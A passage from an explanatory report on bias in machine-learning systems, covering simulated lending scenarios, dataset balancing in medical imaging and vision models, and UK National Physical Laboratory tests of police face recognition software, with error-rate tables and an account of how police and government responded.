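Lattimore and colleagues don't say whether these are relative differences or percentage points, but the numbers are consistent with each other if read as relative differences. In any group, the selection rate times precision equals the base rate times the true positive rate, because both products give the share of the group that is suitable and accepted. In the first scenario, the Indigenous base rate is therefore 0.75 × 0.92 / 0.96 = 0.72 times everyone else's before the remedy, and 0.98 × 0.77 / 1.05 =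 0.72 times after it. The two results should match, because changing the threshold doesn't change who is profitable.

### Accurate data and a lower threshold

In the first scenario, nothing is wrong with the data or the model. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants have lower incomes on average, and income affects profitability. The company selects them 25% less often than other applicants, but accepts the suitable ones only 4% less often. Most of the selection gap comes from the 28% difference in base rates, which is societal bias.

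Where the law allows it, the company could lower the acceptance threshold for Indigenous applicants. In the simulation, this shrinks the selection gap to 2%, and suitable Indigenous applicants become 5% more likely than others to get a contract. But the precision gap widens from 8% to 23%, because the newly accepted applicants had scores just below the old threshold and fewer of them turn out to be profitable. The model's accuracy falls from 87% to 79% for Indigenous applicants and stays at 91% for everyone else. Lattimore and colleagues expect that the company would have to cancel some of the new customers' debts and bear the cost.

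### Outdated records

The second scenario uses records from a time when women were less profitable customers because they more often took long breaks from work. The model is given each applicant's salary, sex and browsing history, but not whether they took a break, and it learns to score applicants lower for being female. Suitable women are 13% less likely than suitable men to get a contract. The women who get one are profitable 5% more often than the men, because they had to meet a higher standard.

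Many companies respond to such a result by deleting the sex column. In the simulation, this reduces the gap for suitable applicants only from 13% to 8%. Browsing history, which had almost no weight in the model before, now gets a large negative weight because it is a good proxy for sex. The proxy is imperfect, so the model also penalises some men who visit websites popular with women and doesn't penalise some women who don't visit them.

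Retraining on current data raises the model's accuracy for women from 88% to 93%, the same as for men. This closes the gap completely because the researchers assumed that sex no longer affects profitability, so there was no societal bias left to reproduce. Lattimore and colleagues suggest that a company with too few recent records to discard the old ones could instead estimate how the pattern has changed over time and adjust the decisions.

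### Why error measures miss label bias

The label-bias scenario simulates the call-centre case described earlier, in which staff prejudice makes south-east Asian customers look less profitable than they are. Their recorded base rate is 90% of everyone else's (0.90 × 0.99 / 0.99, calculated as before). The model fits these records well, so it selects south-east Asian applicants 10% less often than others.

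The gaps in the true positive rate and precision are only 1%, because both are calculated using the faulty records as the correct answers. Rejecting a good customer whom the records list as unprofitable therefore counts as a correct decision. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, since it is 93% for south-east Asian applicants and 94% for others.

The income scenario also combines a large gap in selection with a small gap in the true positive rate, although its cause is societal bias. A lower threshold makes the decisions less accurate when incomes really differ, but Lattimore and colleagues point out that it can improve both accuracy and equality when the labels understate a group's profitability. The company might never notice the improvement, however. If the staff kept behaving in the same way, the newly accepted customers would incur late fees too, and its records would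 make it look as if the company had given up profit for equality.

Better remedies address the label. The company could change how its staff treat customers, or predict an outcome that the staff don't influence. It could also measure the prejudice by comparing how staff respond to similar requests from different customers, and correct for it. With correct labels, the simulated gaps are all 1% or less.

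### Too few young people, or no record of age

The last two scenarios, like the earlier bank example, involve a rule that fits older people but not younger ones. In the fourth scenario, fewer than 100 of the 10,000 records are of people under 25, and the model is 94% accurate for older applicants and 87% accurate for younger ones. Adding 900 records of under-25s, a roughly tenfold increase, raises accuracy to 90% for them and 95% for older applicants, which reduces the gap from seven percentage points to five.

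Under-representation may not fully explain the remaining five points. A logistic regression gives income the same weight for everyone unless the developer adds a separate weight for young people, so the model may be too simple to fit both groups. In the fifth scenario, which uses the same causal assumptions, accuracy for young people reaches 94% once the model can adapt to their age.

The company in the fourth scenario selects young people 23% more often than older people, but it also rejects a larger share of suitable young people than of suitable older people. This is possible because young people in this simulation are about 38% more likely to be profitable (1.23 × 1.02 / 0.91 = 1.38). An auditor who checked only selection rates would conclude that the model favoured young people.

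The fifth scenario has plenty of records of both groups, but Lattimore and colleagues remove age and every proxy for it. Income predicts profitability well for older people, while for younger people profitability depends more on things the company doesn't record. The model has to use one rule for everybody, and suitable young people are 9% less likely to get a contract. Collecting more of the same data would not help. Putting age back raises overall accuracy from 88% to 90% and tips all three measures moderately in young people's favour.

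Accuracy by group is misleading here because, before the remedy, it was higher for young people (91%) than for older people (85%), even though suitable young people were losing out. The scenario also shows that deleting a protected attribute can create a gap, although deleting sex in the second scenario reduced one. Lattimore and colleagues attribute the problem to the data in one place and to the model's design in another, which is understandable because a missing feature and an inflexible model have the same effect.

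### Changing the sex ratio in medical images

Researchers using real data can test whether a group's share of the data affects a gap, even though they can't look up the gap's true source. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test on neural networks trained to detect 14 chest diseases in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. They kept the total number of images and the number of images of each disease the same. They repeated the comparison of all-male and all-female training data 20 times with different random selections.

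The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Models trained on one sex did worse on the other. When one sex supplied only a quarter of the images, average performance for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced dataset. But increasing a sex's share from half to all of the images brought no significant improvement for that sex. The researchers confirmed the general pattern in a second image collection, CheXpert, and with two other network designs.

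*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023), a re-analysis three years later, also found that a group's share of the training data affects how well a model does on that group, but that imbalance wasn't the only cause of the gaps. If it were, models would always do better on the majority sex, and for most diseases they didn't. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), models trained on NIH images did better on men even when all the training images were of women. In CheXpert, the pattern was reversed.

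Weng and colleagues tested whether breast tissue causes the gap between men and women by obscuring the lungs. They cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image, and the gap remained. They also trained models on each collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from NIH, regardless of which collection the models were trained on. More balanced training data would probably not remove such a gap, because much of it seems to come from the NIH images or their labels.

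If labeling errors are more common for one sex, part of the measured gap may not be a real difference in how well the model detects disease. Software extracted the labels from doctors' reports and sometimes misread "no change from previous" as "no finding", so a sick patient was labeled healthy. Some NIH patients had as many as 184 images. When Weng and colleagues used one image per patient and preferred images with a recorded disease, performance was considerably better than when they chose an image at random. They interpret this as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong.

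A model can also learn to rely on something other than the disease. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) were more likely to classify an X-ray as negative if it showed no chest drain. Drains are a treatment for the condition, so patients who have one have usually been diagnosed already. The model does worse on untreated patients, who most need it, and balancing the data by sex does not fix this.

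Developers therefore need to know which imbalance to correct. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have built G-AUDIT, a tool that checks a medical dataset for attributes that could cause bias before a model is trained on it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026). In a set of images, the attributes with the highest risk were image height, image width and year of collection. In a set of health records, clinical specialty carried a higher risk than patients' sex or race for several tasks.

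### When balance helps and when it doesn't

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) used one dataset to build training sets with seven different sex ratios, then tested all the models on equal numbers of men and women. The performance gap between the sexes depended on the training data, but not symmetrically. The standard model did better on men when men supplied 95% of the training images, but about equally well on both sexes when women supplied 95%.

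With age, by contrast, the models always did best on younger patients, whether the training set was mostly young, mostly old or balanced. Of the 2,348 images in the mostly old set, only about 120 (5%) came from people aged 50 or under and about 820 came from people over 80, yet the model still did worse on the people over 80. Lesions in older people may be harder to classify from a photograph, which Chen and colleagues would call a difference in noise. A model poorly suited to older skin could have the same effect. The mostly old set was also only about half the size of the others, so it contained no more images of people over 80 than the balanced set did. Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had only five random selections for each mixture.

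Other results show that how well a model performs on a group doesn't depend only on the group's share of the training data. Raumanns and colleagues cite a commercial skin-cancer model that showed no significant sex gap despite mostly male training data, and a brain-scan model for Alzheimer's disease that did markedly better on women despite balanced data. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) trained models to predict patients' sex, age group and race from tissue slides. The models were worse at identifying White patients than Black patients, even though White patients supplied more training cases, and balancing the data left the ranking of groups by performance largely unchanged.

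Balance does seem to matter for deepfake detection. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compared detectors trained on equal numbers of real and fake videos. One training set was balanced, while the other was 65% male and had more than three times as many white people as Black people. The balanced set led to better detection and smaller gaps between groups. The two sets also matched in the number of individuals and in the software used to make the fakes, so the difference probably comes from the mix of people.

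A narrower gap can also mean that models identify some groups less accurately. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports how often models correctly identified women and men after training on different face datasets. These include UTKFace, an existing dataset, and BalancedFace, whose makers added images of missing groups.

| Correctly identified | UTKFace | BalancedFace |
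|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.0% | 72.1% |
| Black men | 92.5% | 73.5% |
| White women | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| White men | 80.1% | 76.0% |

The gap between Black and white women falls from 28 points to about 6, mostly because the model improves on Black women. But its accuracy for Black men drops by 19 points. The first model called too many Black faces male, and the second spreads its mistakes more evenly between Black men and women. That may well be fairer, but average accuracy for Black people falls slightly, from 73.8% to 72.8%, if men and women are equally numerous. The two datasets also contain different photographs, so balance may not explain the whole difference.

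### Stereotypes in balanced images

Balancing the data is less effective when the problem is an association, such as the one between women and cooking. In one photo collection, women were shown cooking twice as often as men, but a model trained on it predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether equal numbers of women and men would prevent this exaggeration.

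Wang and colleagues trained a second model to guess whether a photograph showed a man or a woman from the activity label alone. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the original data, the second model was right 68% of the time using the true labels and 77% using the first model's predictions. They then removed photographs until each activity had equal numbers of men and women. After this change, the second model was right only 54% of the time using the true labels, but still 75% using the first model's predictions.

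They attribute this to things in the photographs that nobody labelled. Suppose the photographs show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in cooking scenes and, across the whole collection, appear more often with women than with men. The model may learn to predict cooking when a photograph includes a child, and so predict it more often for women. Developers can't balance the data for such features unless they know the features are there.

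The result was weaker in a second collection, where the success rate for guessing gender from the model's predictions fell from 70% to 63% after balancing. Wang and colleagues still concluded that balancing did not reduce the exaggeration, because they compared each model with a hypothetical one that was equally accurate but made only random mistakes. Their conclusion depends heavily on this comparison, since balancing had cut the collection from about 22,800 training images to 6,200 and made the model much less accurate. Also, a model whose predictions can be used to guess gender does not necessarily make more mistakes about one gender.

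It worked better to penalise the model during training whenever another network could guess gender from its internal representation. For the activity photographs, this cut the exaggeration by two-thirds but slightly reduced accuracy. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns that removing demographic information can create new bias. Its X-ray experiment deletes half the images of women with a disease, making the disease more common among the men in the data. Sex then helps to predict the disease, so a method that removes all traces of sex may also remove useful medical information. The simulated company had a similar problem when it could no longer see applicants' ages.

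Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested balancing on a much larger scale. They trained more than 150 models to match images with text, each on a billion pairs from the web. They measured whether a model leaned towards "man" or "woman" for random pictures that gave no reason for either, and how strongly it linked each gender with particular occupations.

Training on more of the web barely improved the first measure and strengthened the links with occupations. This is what one would expect from societal bias, since a larger sample of the web contains the same stereotypes. Balancing the data by dropping about 10% of the examples reduced both problems. This deliberately made the data a less accurate sample of the web, whereas adding missing X-rays makes a medical dataset more complete.

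Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training largely corrected the general lean towards one gender, but the links between gender and occupations weakened only in proportion to the share of training that used balanced data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend using balanced data from the start. They also tried to break the links between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced the general lean but strengthened the occupational links, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

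Balancing left most of the stereotyping in place. The researchers showed a later model, trained on better-filtered data, a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which person had a given job. For the most stereotyped occupation, balancing reduced the difference in how often the model chose each gender from 39 to 30 points on one test set, from 38 to 34 on another and from 28 to 21 on a third. The model's general quality improved slightly. In the earlier models, balancing had improved image classification but worsened searches for matching images and captions, because it removed many pictures of people.

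### Reweighting and synthetic examples

A developer who can't collect more data can give existing records more weight. Lattimore and colleagues suggest weighting every protected group equally, regardless of size, but warn that this amplifies unusual cases. If each of 100 young people in a dataset counts ten times, one unusual customer has the influence of ten. Reweighting can correct a group's share of the data, as in the bank example, but it adds no information about the group.

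Developers can also repeat records from the small group, or discard records from the large one. In a simple model, repeating a record ten times is the same as giving it ten times the weight, but in large neural networks the choice of method can matter a great deal. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared weighting, repeating and discarding on two standard image collections, and found that the choice dramatically changed accuracy for the worst-off group but hardly changed average accuracy. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say weights may fail because a large enough network can fit every training example perfectly, whatever the weights. They discarded examples instead, since earlier research had found that this tends to work better.

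Despite these problems, simple balancing is hard to beat. Weng and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for reducing bias in chest X-ray models in which it was one of the best. Raumanns and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Stanley and colleagues, who added artificial biases to brain scans and found that reweighting effectively reduced those biases.

Developers can also use a generative model to produce new images of an under-represented group and add them to the training data. According to Raumanns and colleagues, Ktena and colleagues found in 2024 that this improved fairness for tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin images. But the generator has to learn what the group looks like from real images. If there are very few, its output may be repetitive or wrong. It also can't supply medical variation that nobody has photographed. *D3G* (2025) also generates demographically diverse images,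 but it uses them without further training, so it isn't evidence about synthetic training data.

### Adding data from elsewhere

Hospitals often have no more records of their own to add, so they use records from other hospitals. This introduces distribution shift, because patients, equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) showed in *The Data Addition Dilemma* that adding sources can reduce overall accuracy and worsen results for the worst-off group.

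In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals to test how adding training data affects accuracy for different groups. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another and tested it on 400 patients from the first. At one hospital, every outside source improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly all reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was listed as "other". At another, accuracy rose overall and for white patients but sometimes fell considerably for Black patients. In some cases, accuracy for a group fell even when the additional patients came from the same hospital.

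No obvious rule for choosing a source worked reliably. Sources that increased a group's share of the data, or that had more patients from the group, did not consistently help it. Choosing patients similar to those in the test hospital made no clear difference. These negative results may partly reflect small numbers. If 40 of the 400 test patients belong to a group, one extra mistake lowers the group's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, which could hide a modest benefit.

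Tan and colleagues did find a strong tendency for models to be less accurate for a group when the share of the group they predicted to have the outcome differed from the true share. Adding data from a hospital where the outcome is much more or less common can cause such a mismatch. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a model that predicts an outcome for 30% of a group when the true figure is 20% must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. The best results came from combining extra data with recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's probabilities to match observed rates.

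Adding outside data can also narrow the gaps between groups. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes research by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues in which training on a mixture of three chest X-ray collections halved the gaps in true positive rates between groups. The paper attributes this to demographic diversity, but the mixture also combined different hospitals and labelling methods, and any of these could have contributed. A developer has to test a model trained on the combined data on each group, since neither the size of a new source nor its mix of people is enough to predict the result.

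### How large the problem is in use

These experiments can show that a cause produces a gap, but they show little about how large the gap is in practice. In the simulated company, South-east Asian applicants lost 10% of their contracts because of the amount of prejudice the researchers wrote into the data, and a real call centre might have far less or far more. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions, such as the share of people who are profitable, would be difficult to measure in reality.

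Experimenters also tend to test extreme mixtures, because large differences are easier to detect. Larrazabal and colleagues found clear harm when a quarter of the images or fewer came from one sex. Women supply about 44% of the images in the full NIH collection and about 40% in CheXpert. The experiment is therefore a good reason to avoid severe imbalance, but weak evidence that the sex ratios in these two collections do much harm.

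The test data is usually artificial too. Raumanns and colleagues deliberately tested on equal numbers from each group, and say that predicting real-life performance would require a test set that matches the actual population. When they tried their models on smartphone photographs from Brazil and on images from Italy, overall performance and the pattern of bias both changed. A gap measured at one clinic may therefore be larger, smaller or reversed at another.

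AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, so a difference in AUC does not translate directly into harm. The number of missed diagnoses also depends on the threshold for flagging a patient, how common the disease is and whether a doctor checks the result. If two hospitals used the same model with the same AUC gap, one might miss many more sick women than men, while the other might miss very few patients of either sex because it used a lower threshold and had a second reader for every scan.

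## Tests of face recognition systems

People outside a company can measure the gap in a finished product's error rates between groups without seeing its training data. They feed in cases for which they know the right answer and count the mistakes for each group. This method works well for face recognition because whether two photographs show the same person isn't a matter of opinion, so label bias hardly arises, and inequality in society doesn't change the right answer. If software mistakes Black women for one another more often than it mistakes White men for one another, the cause must be in the software, its training data or the photographs.

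### Early tests of commercial products

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by sex and skin tone. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

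Buolamwini and Gebru also examined two public image collections that researchers used to test such software. About 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin, and darker-skinned women made up 4% and 7%. This helps explain how a product could score well in earlier tests and still fail so often on darker-skinned women, which Suresh and Guttag would call evaluation bias. The figures are weaker evidence of what caused the failures, because the companies had not disclosed their training data.

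Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 35% to 17% at IBM, from 35% to 4% at Face++ and from 21% to 2% at Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first test, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The improvement shows that the photographs contained enough information for much more accurate results. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from extra training images, because Microsoft, for example, said that it had both expanded its training data and improved the model.

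In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first large study of demographic differences in face recognition, covering 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs. False positives, in which the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people, were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. Using good-quality photographs from official applications, NIST found the highest false positive rates among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and the lowest among Eastern Europeans. Women generally had higher false positive rates than men. Differences between groups were much smaller for false negatives, in which the software fails to match two photographs of the same person.

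Several algorithms from Chinese developers were an exception, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. NIST suggested that training data might be the reason but did not investigate it.

Large gaps between groups remain in newer software. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports that the best-performing system in March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. CaraComp takes the figure from the Federation of American Scientists, whose analysis draws on NIST's continuing tests. It compares the extremes among many groups, so it is much larger than a comparison of all women with all men would be. The ratio also shows little about how common the errors are. If the men had one false match per million comparisons, the women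 would have one per 2,800.

### The software on the UK's Police National Database

British police use retrospective face recognition to identify people after a crime. An officer submits a picture, such as a security camera image, and software made by the company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of this software. A trained operator checks the faces the software returns, and an investigator is supposed to look for other evidence before acting on a match.

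The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, described the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office commissioned. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. They included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 53 Asian women, 45 Asian men, 82 White women and 86 White men. The pictures were custody-style portraits, selfies, and smartphone and camera photographs taken indoors and outdoors.

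The laboratory searched for each picture in a database of about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000 from each of the same six groups. It ran every search in two ways, once with another photograph of the volunteer in the database and once without, except that some portraits served only for the second kind of search. This gives two measures:

- the true positive identification rate, which is the share of searches that return the right person when that person is in the database
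- the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches that return somebody when the right person is not in the database

The software gives every pair of faces a similarity score. With no minimum score, its top result was correct in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. But a search with no minimum score also returns faces when the person isn't in the database, and all of those are wrong. Police can reduce these errors by ignoring faces that score below a set minimum.

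| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True positives, everyone** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **False positives, everyone** | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
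| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. All these differences were statistically significant, except the one between Asian and Black volunteers.

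The size of the gap depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.8, Black women had roughly 100 times as many false positives as White women, and the two rates differed by about 10 percentage points. At 0.7, Black women had fewer than five times as many, but the difference grew to 57 points. A lower threshold therefore reduces the ratio while exposing many more Black women to false matches.

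The ratio of 100 is also very imprecise. White volunteers supplied roughly 1,600 searches, and 0.04% of 1,600 is less than one, so their rate probably comes from a single false positive. The rate for Black women is also uncertain because it is based on only 60 people. Its standard error is 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%, though even 5% would be far above the rate for White women.

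At a match threshold of 0.9, there were no false positives, but of the volunteers who were in the database, the software found 97.9% of those who were Asian, 91.3% of those who were White and 86.9% of those who were Black. A missed match rarely harms the person in the picture if that person is a suspect. It may matter more to the victim of the crime, or when police are trying to identify somebody who is missing or dead.

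### Who the police search for

When the software returns the wrong person from the database, police may treat that person as a suspect. The person returned usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture, so the number of innocent Black people returned depends on both how often the software misidentifies Black faces and how often police search for Black suspects.

The National Physical Laboratory estimated both effects. It kept the software and the threshold (0.7) the same and reweighted each group's searches, first to match the population of England and Wales, then to match arrests. The table compares each group's share of the searches with its share of the top-ranked false matches. The arrest shares are calculated from the arrest numbers the laboratory lists.

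| | Searches, by population | False matches | Searches, by arrests | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 43% | 16% | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 43% | 33% | 13% | 14% |
| Asian men | 5% | 15% | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 5% | 17% | 1% | 4% |
| Black men | 2% | 5% | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 2% | 15% | 1% | 9% |

With the same software, Black men's share of the false matches triples, from 5% to 16%, when the searches reflect arrests instead of population. The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. This holds for Black men, whose share of the searches rises about fourfold between the two scenarios, while the software only roughly doubles their share of the false matches. But Black women make up 1% of the searches in the arrest scenario and 9% of the false matches. The software accounts for this difference,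 so the laboratory's conclusion does not hold for them.

Tests rarely measure both algorithmic and societal bias in the same system. The difference between a group's share of searches and its share of false matches is algorithmic bias. A group's share of searches may also differ from its share of the population, and this difference arises outside the software. Some of this difference may be societal bias, but arrest figures can't show how much comes from unequal policing and how much from differences in crime, for the reasons raised in the COMPAS dispute.

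The arrest scenario is hypothetical, and the mix of people in real searches may differ. Figures from South Wales suggest that officers' choice of whom to check can be very uneven. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) cites police data showing that ethnic minority people made up 24% of those selected by officers for face scans with a mobile device in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population. Part of this difference may reflect where officers patrol, since the ethnic mix of people in a city centre can differ from that of the whole region's residents.

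The test database also differs from the real one, which is unbalanced and about 100 times as large. A larger database is more likely to contain a lookalike. If the real database's photographs follow the arrest figures, it has around 190,000 images of Black women, six times as many as the test database, and 13 million of White men, over 400 times as many. False positives could then rise much more for White men than for Black women, and the real gap could be a good deal smaller than the measured one. Every group would have many more false matches at any given threshold.

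### Newer software on the same photographs

The Home Office has bought software from Idemia to replace the Cognitec software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and custody images. On Idemia's similarity scale, which differs from Cognitec's, pairs of photographs of different people scored at most 3,051, and pairs of the same person scored at least 3,981. Any threshold between these numbers gave a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for every group.

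Some of the gaps reappeared outside that range. At a threshold low enough to produce a 5% false positive rate overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, though differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant. At a threshold high enough to miss 5% of true matches, the software found 90.2% of Black women and 96.0% of White men.

These gaps are still much narrower than Cognitec's. When Idemia's overall false positive rate was 2.0%, its rate for Black women was about three and a half times its rate for White women (3.8% against 1.1%). At a similar overall rate of 2.7%, Cognitec's rate for Black women was about 100 times its rate for White women.

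A system that made no errors in a test on 401 people may still make them in use. Black women accounted for around 600 of the searches, and a system with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.5% could produce no errors in that many attempts. A larger database will also contain closer lookalikes, and blurred pictures will lower the scores of true matches. Both changes narrow the gap between the scores of true and false matches. If the two ranges overlap, police will again have to choose between missed matches and false ones.

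Live face recognition is harder because it scans people as they walk past and compares their faces with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested Corsight's software on video of the volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff, with a watchlist of 180,000 faces. At a threshold of 55, which some police forces have used, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. Differences between groups were not statistically significant, and the laboratory judged the software equitable at this setting.

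That conclusion is based on only seven false alerts involving three people. The group averages imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, whom the software misidentified on half of her ten walks. With so few errors, a test could easily miss a real gap. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts and the differences became significant, with a rate of 2.7% for Black women and zero for White volunteers. At 40, the rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for White women. The pattern resembles Cognitec's, and a higher threshold mainly makes such errors rarer.

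The laboratory's definition of "equitable" also depends on how often false alerts would occur in practice. With a watchlist of 18,000 faces and a threshold of 50, about 1 in 375 passing Black women would trigger a false alert. This exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 in police guidance, so the laboratory calls the software inequitable. The laboratory expects a watchlist a tenth of the size to produce a tenth as many false alerts. With 1,800 faces, the rate would be about 1 in 3,700, and the same software at the same threshold would count as equitable. The ratio of the false alert rate for Black women to the rates for other groups would be the same in both cases.

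Conditions on the street affected the rate of correct matches slightly more than demographic differences did. The software recognised 84% of the volunteers on its watchlist on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. More Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly Circus day, which may have raised the software's measured recognition rate for Black people.

### How police used the results

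Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the Cognitec software was biased. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, based on internal documents, that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

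The forces' complaint has some substance, but the figures can't show how much. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of true matches, a far smaller drop than the fall from 56% to 14%. Most of the lost results may have been false matches, in which case police lost little of value. Alternatively, true matches may score much lower when the picture comes from a poor security camera, in which case the higher threshold did hide many offenders. Police could find out by taking old searches in which they later confirmed the person's identity and checking how many of the correct matches would have met the higher threshold.

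The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The official *Summary* puts the true positive rate at the operational setting at over 99%, which suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, based on the laboratory's results. The gaps in false positives are large at those thresholds. The *Summary* describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

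Essex Police made a different mistake, basing its planned threshold on a test of another company's software. In 2025 *Computer Weekly* reported on documents, obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which showed that the force planned to run its live system at 0.6 or above because false positives were supposedly equal across groups at that level. The figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's earlier test of NEC's software, but Essex used Corsight. Each product has its own scale (Idemia's scores run into the thousands), and the laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable.

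Essex Police later paused its live system after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that academics found Black people significantly more likely to be identified than members of other ethnic groups. A higher identification rate does not necessarily mean a higher error rate. If cameras recognise wanted Black people more reliably than wanted White people, the police will treat the two groups unequally even if they stop no innocent people.

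Regulators and the public found out about the Cognitec results much later than the police did. Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a collection of parliamentary records. The government published the report in December 2025. The ICO's deputy commissioner said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the regulator had heard about the bias only the week before, and called this disappointing.

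The government's main answer was that people check every match. Police reissued their training and guidance, and ministers asked the police inspectorate to examine how the checks worked in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the inspectorate's November 2026 report, some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on matches without making enough further enquiries. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

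According to CaraComp, the inspectorate's figures show 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The earlier figure was 56%, but the two percentages may not cover the same searches.

Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because officers don't always record why someone became a suspect. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes the case of Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton. Police held him for almost ten hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited, because the software had confused him with another man of south Asian heritage. The case shows that a false match can get past the human checks, though not how often this happens.

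In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised an independent watchdog and a requirement to test police technology for bias. It also described the new retrospective algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias" and said that forces could adopt it from 2027. That claim goes further than the laboratory's finding that the software made no errors on one set of photographs within a certain range of thresholds. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomed the plans but asked for more detail, including how national technical standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough resources.

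### Why the software makes unequal errors

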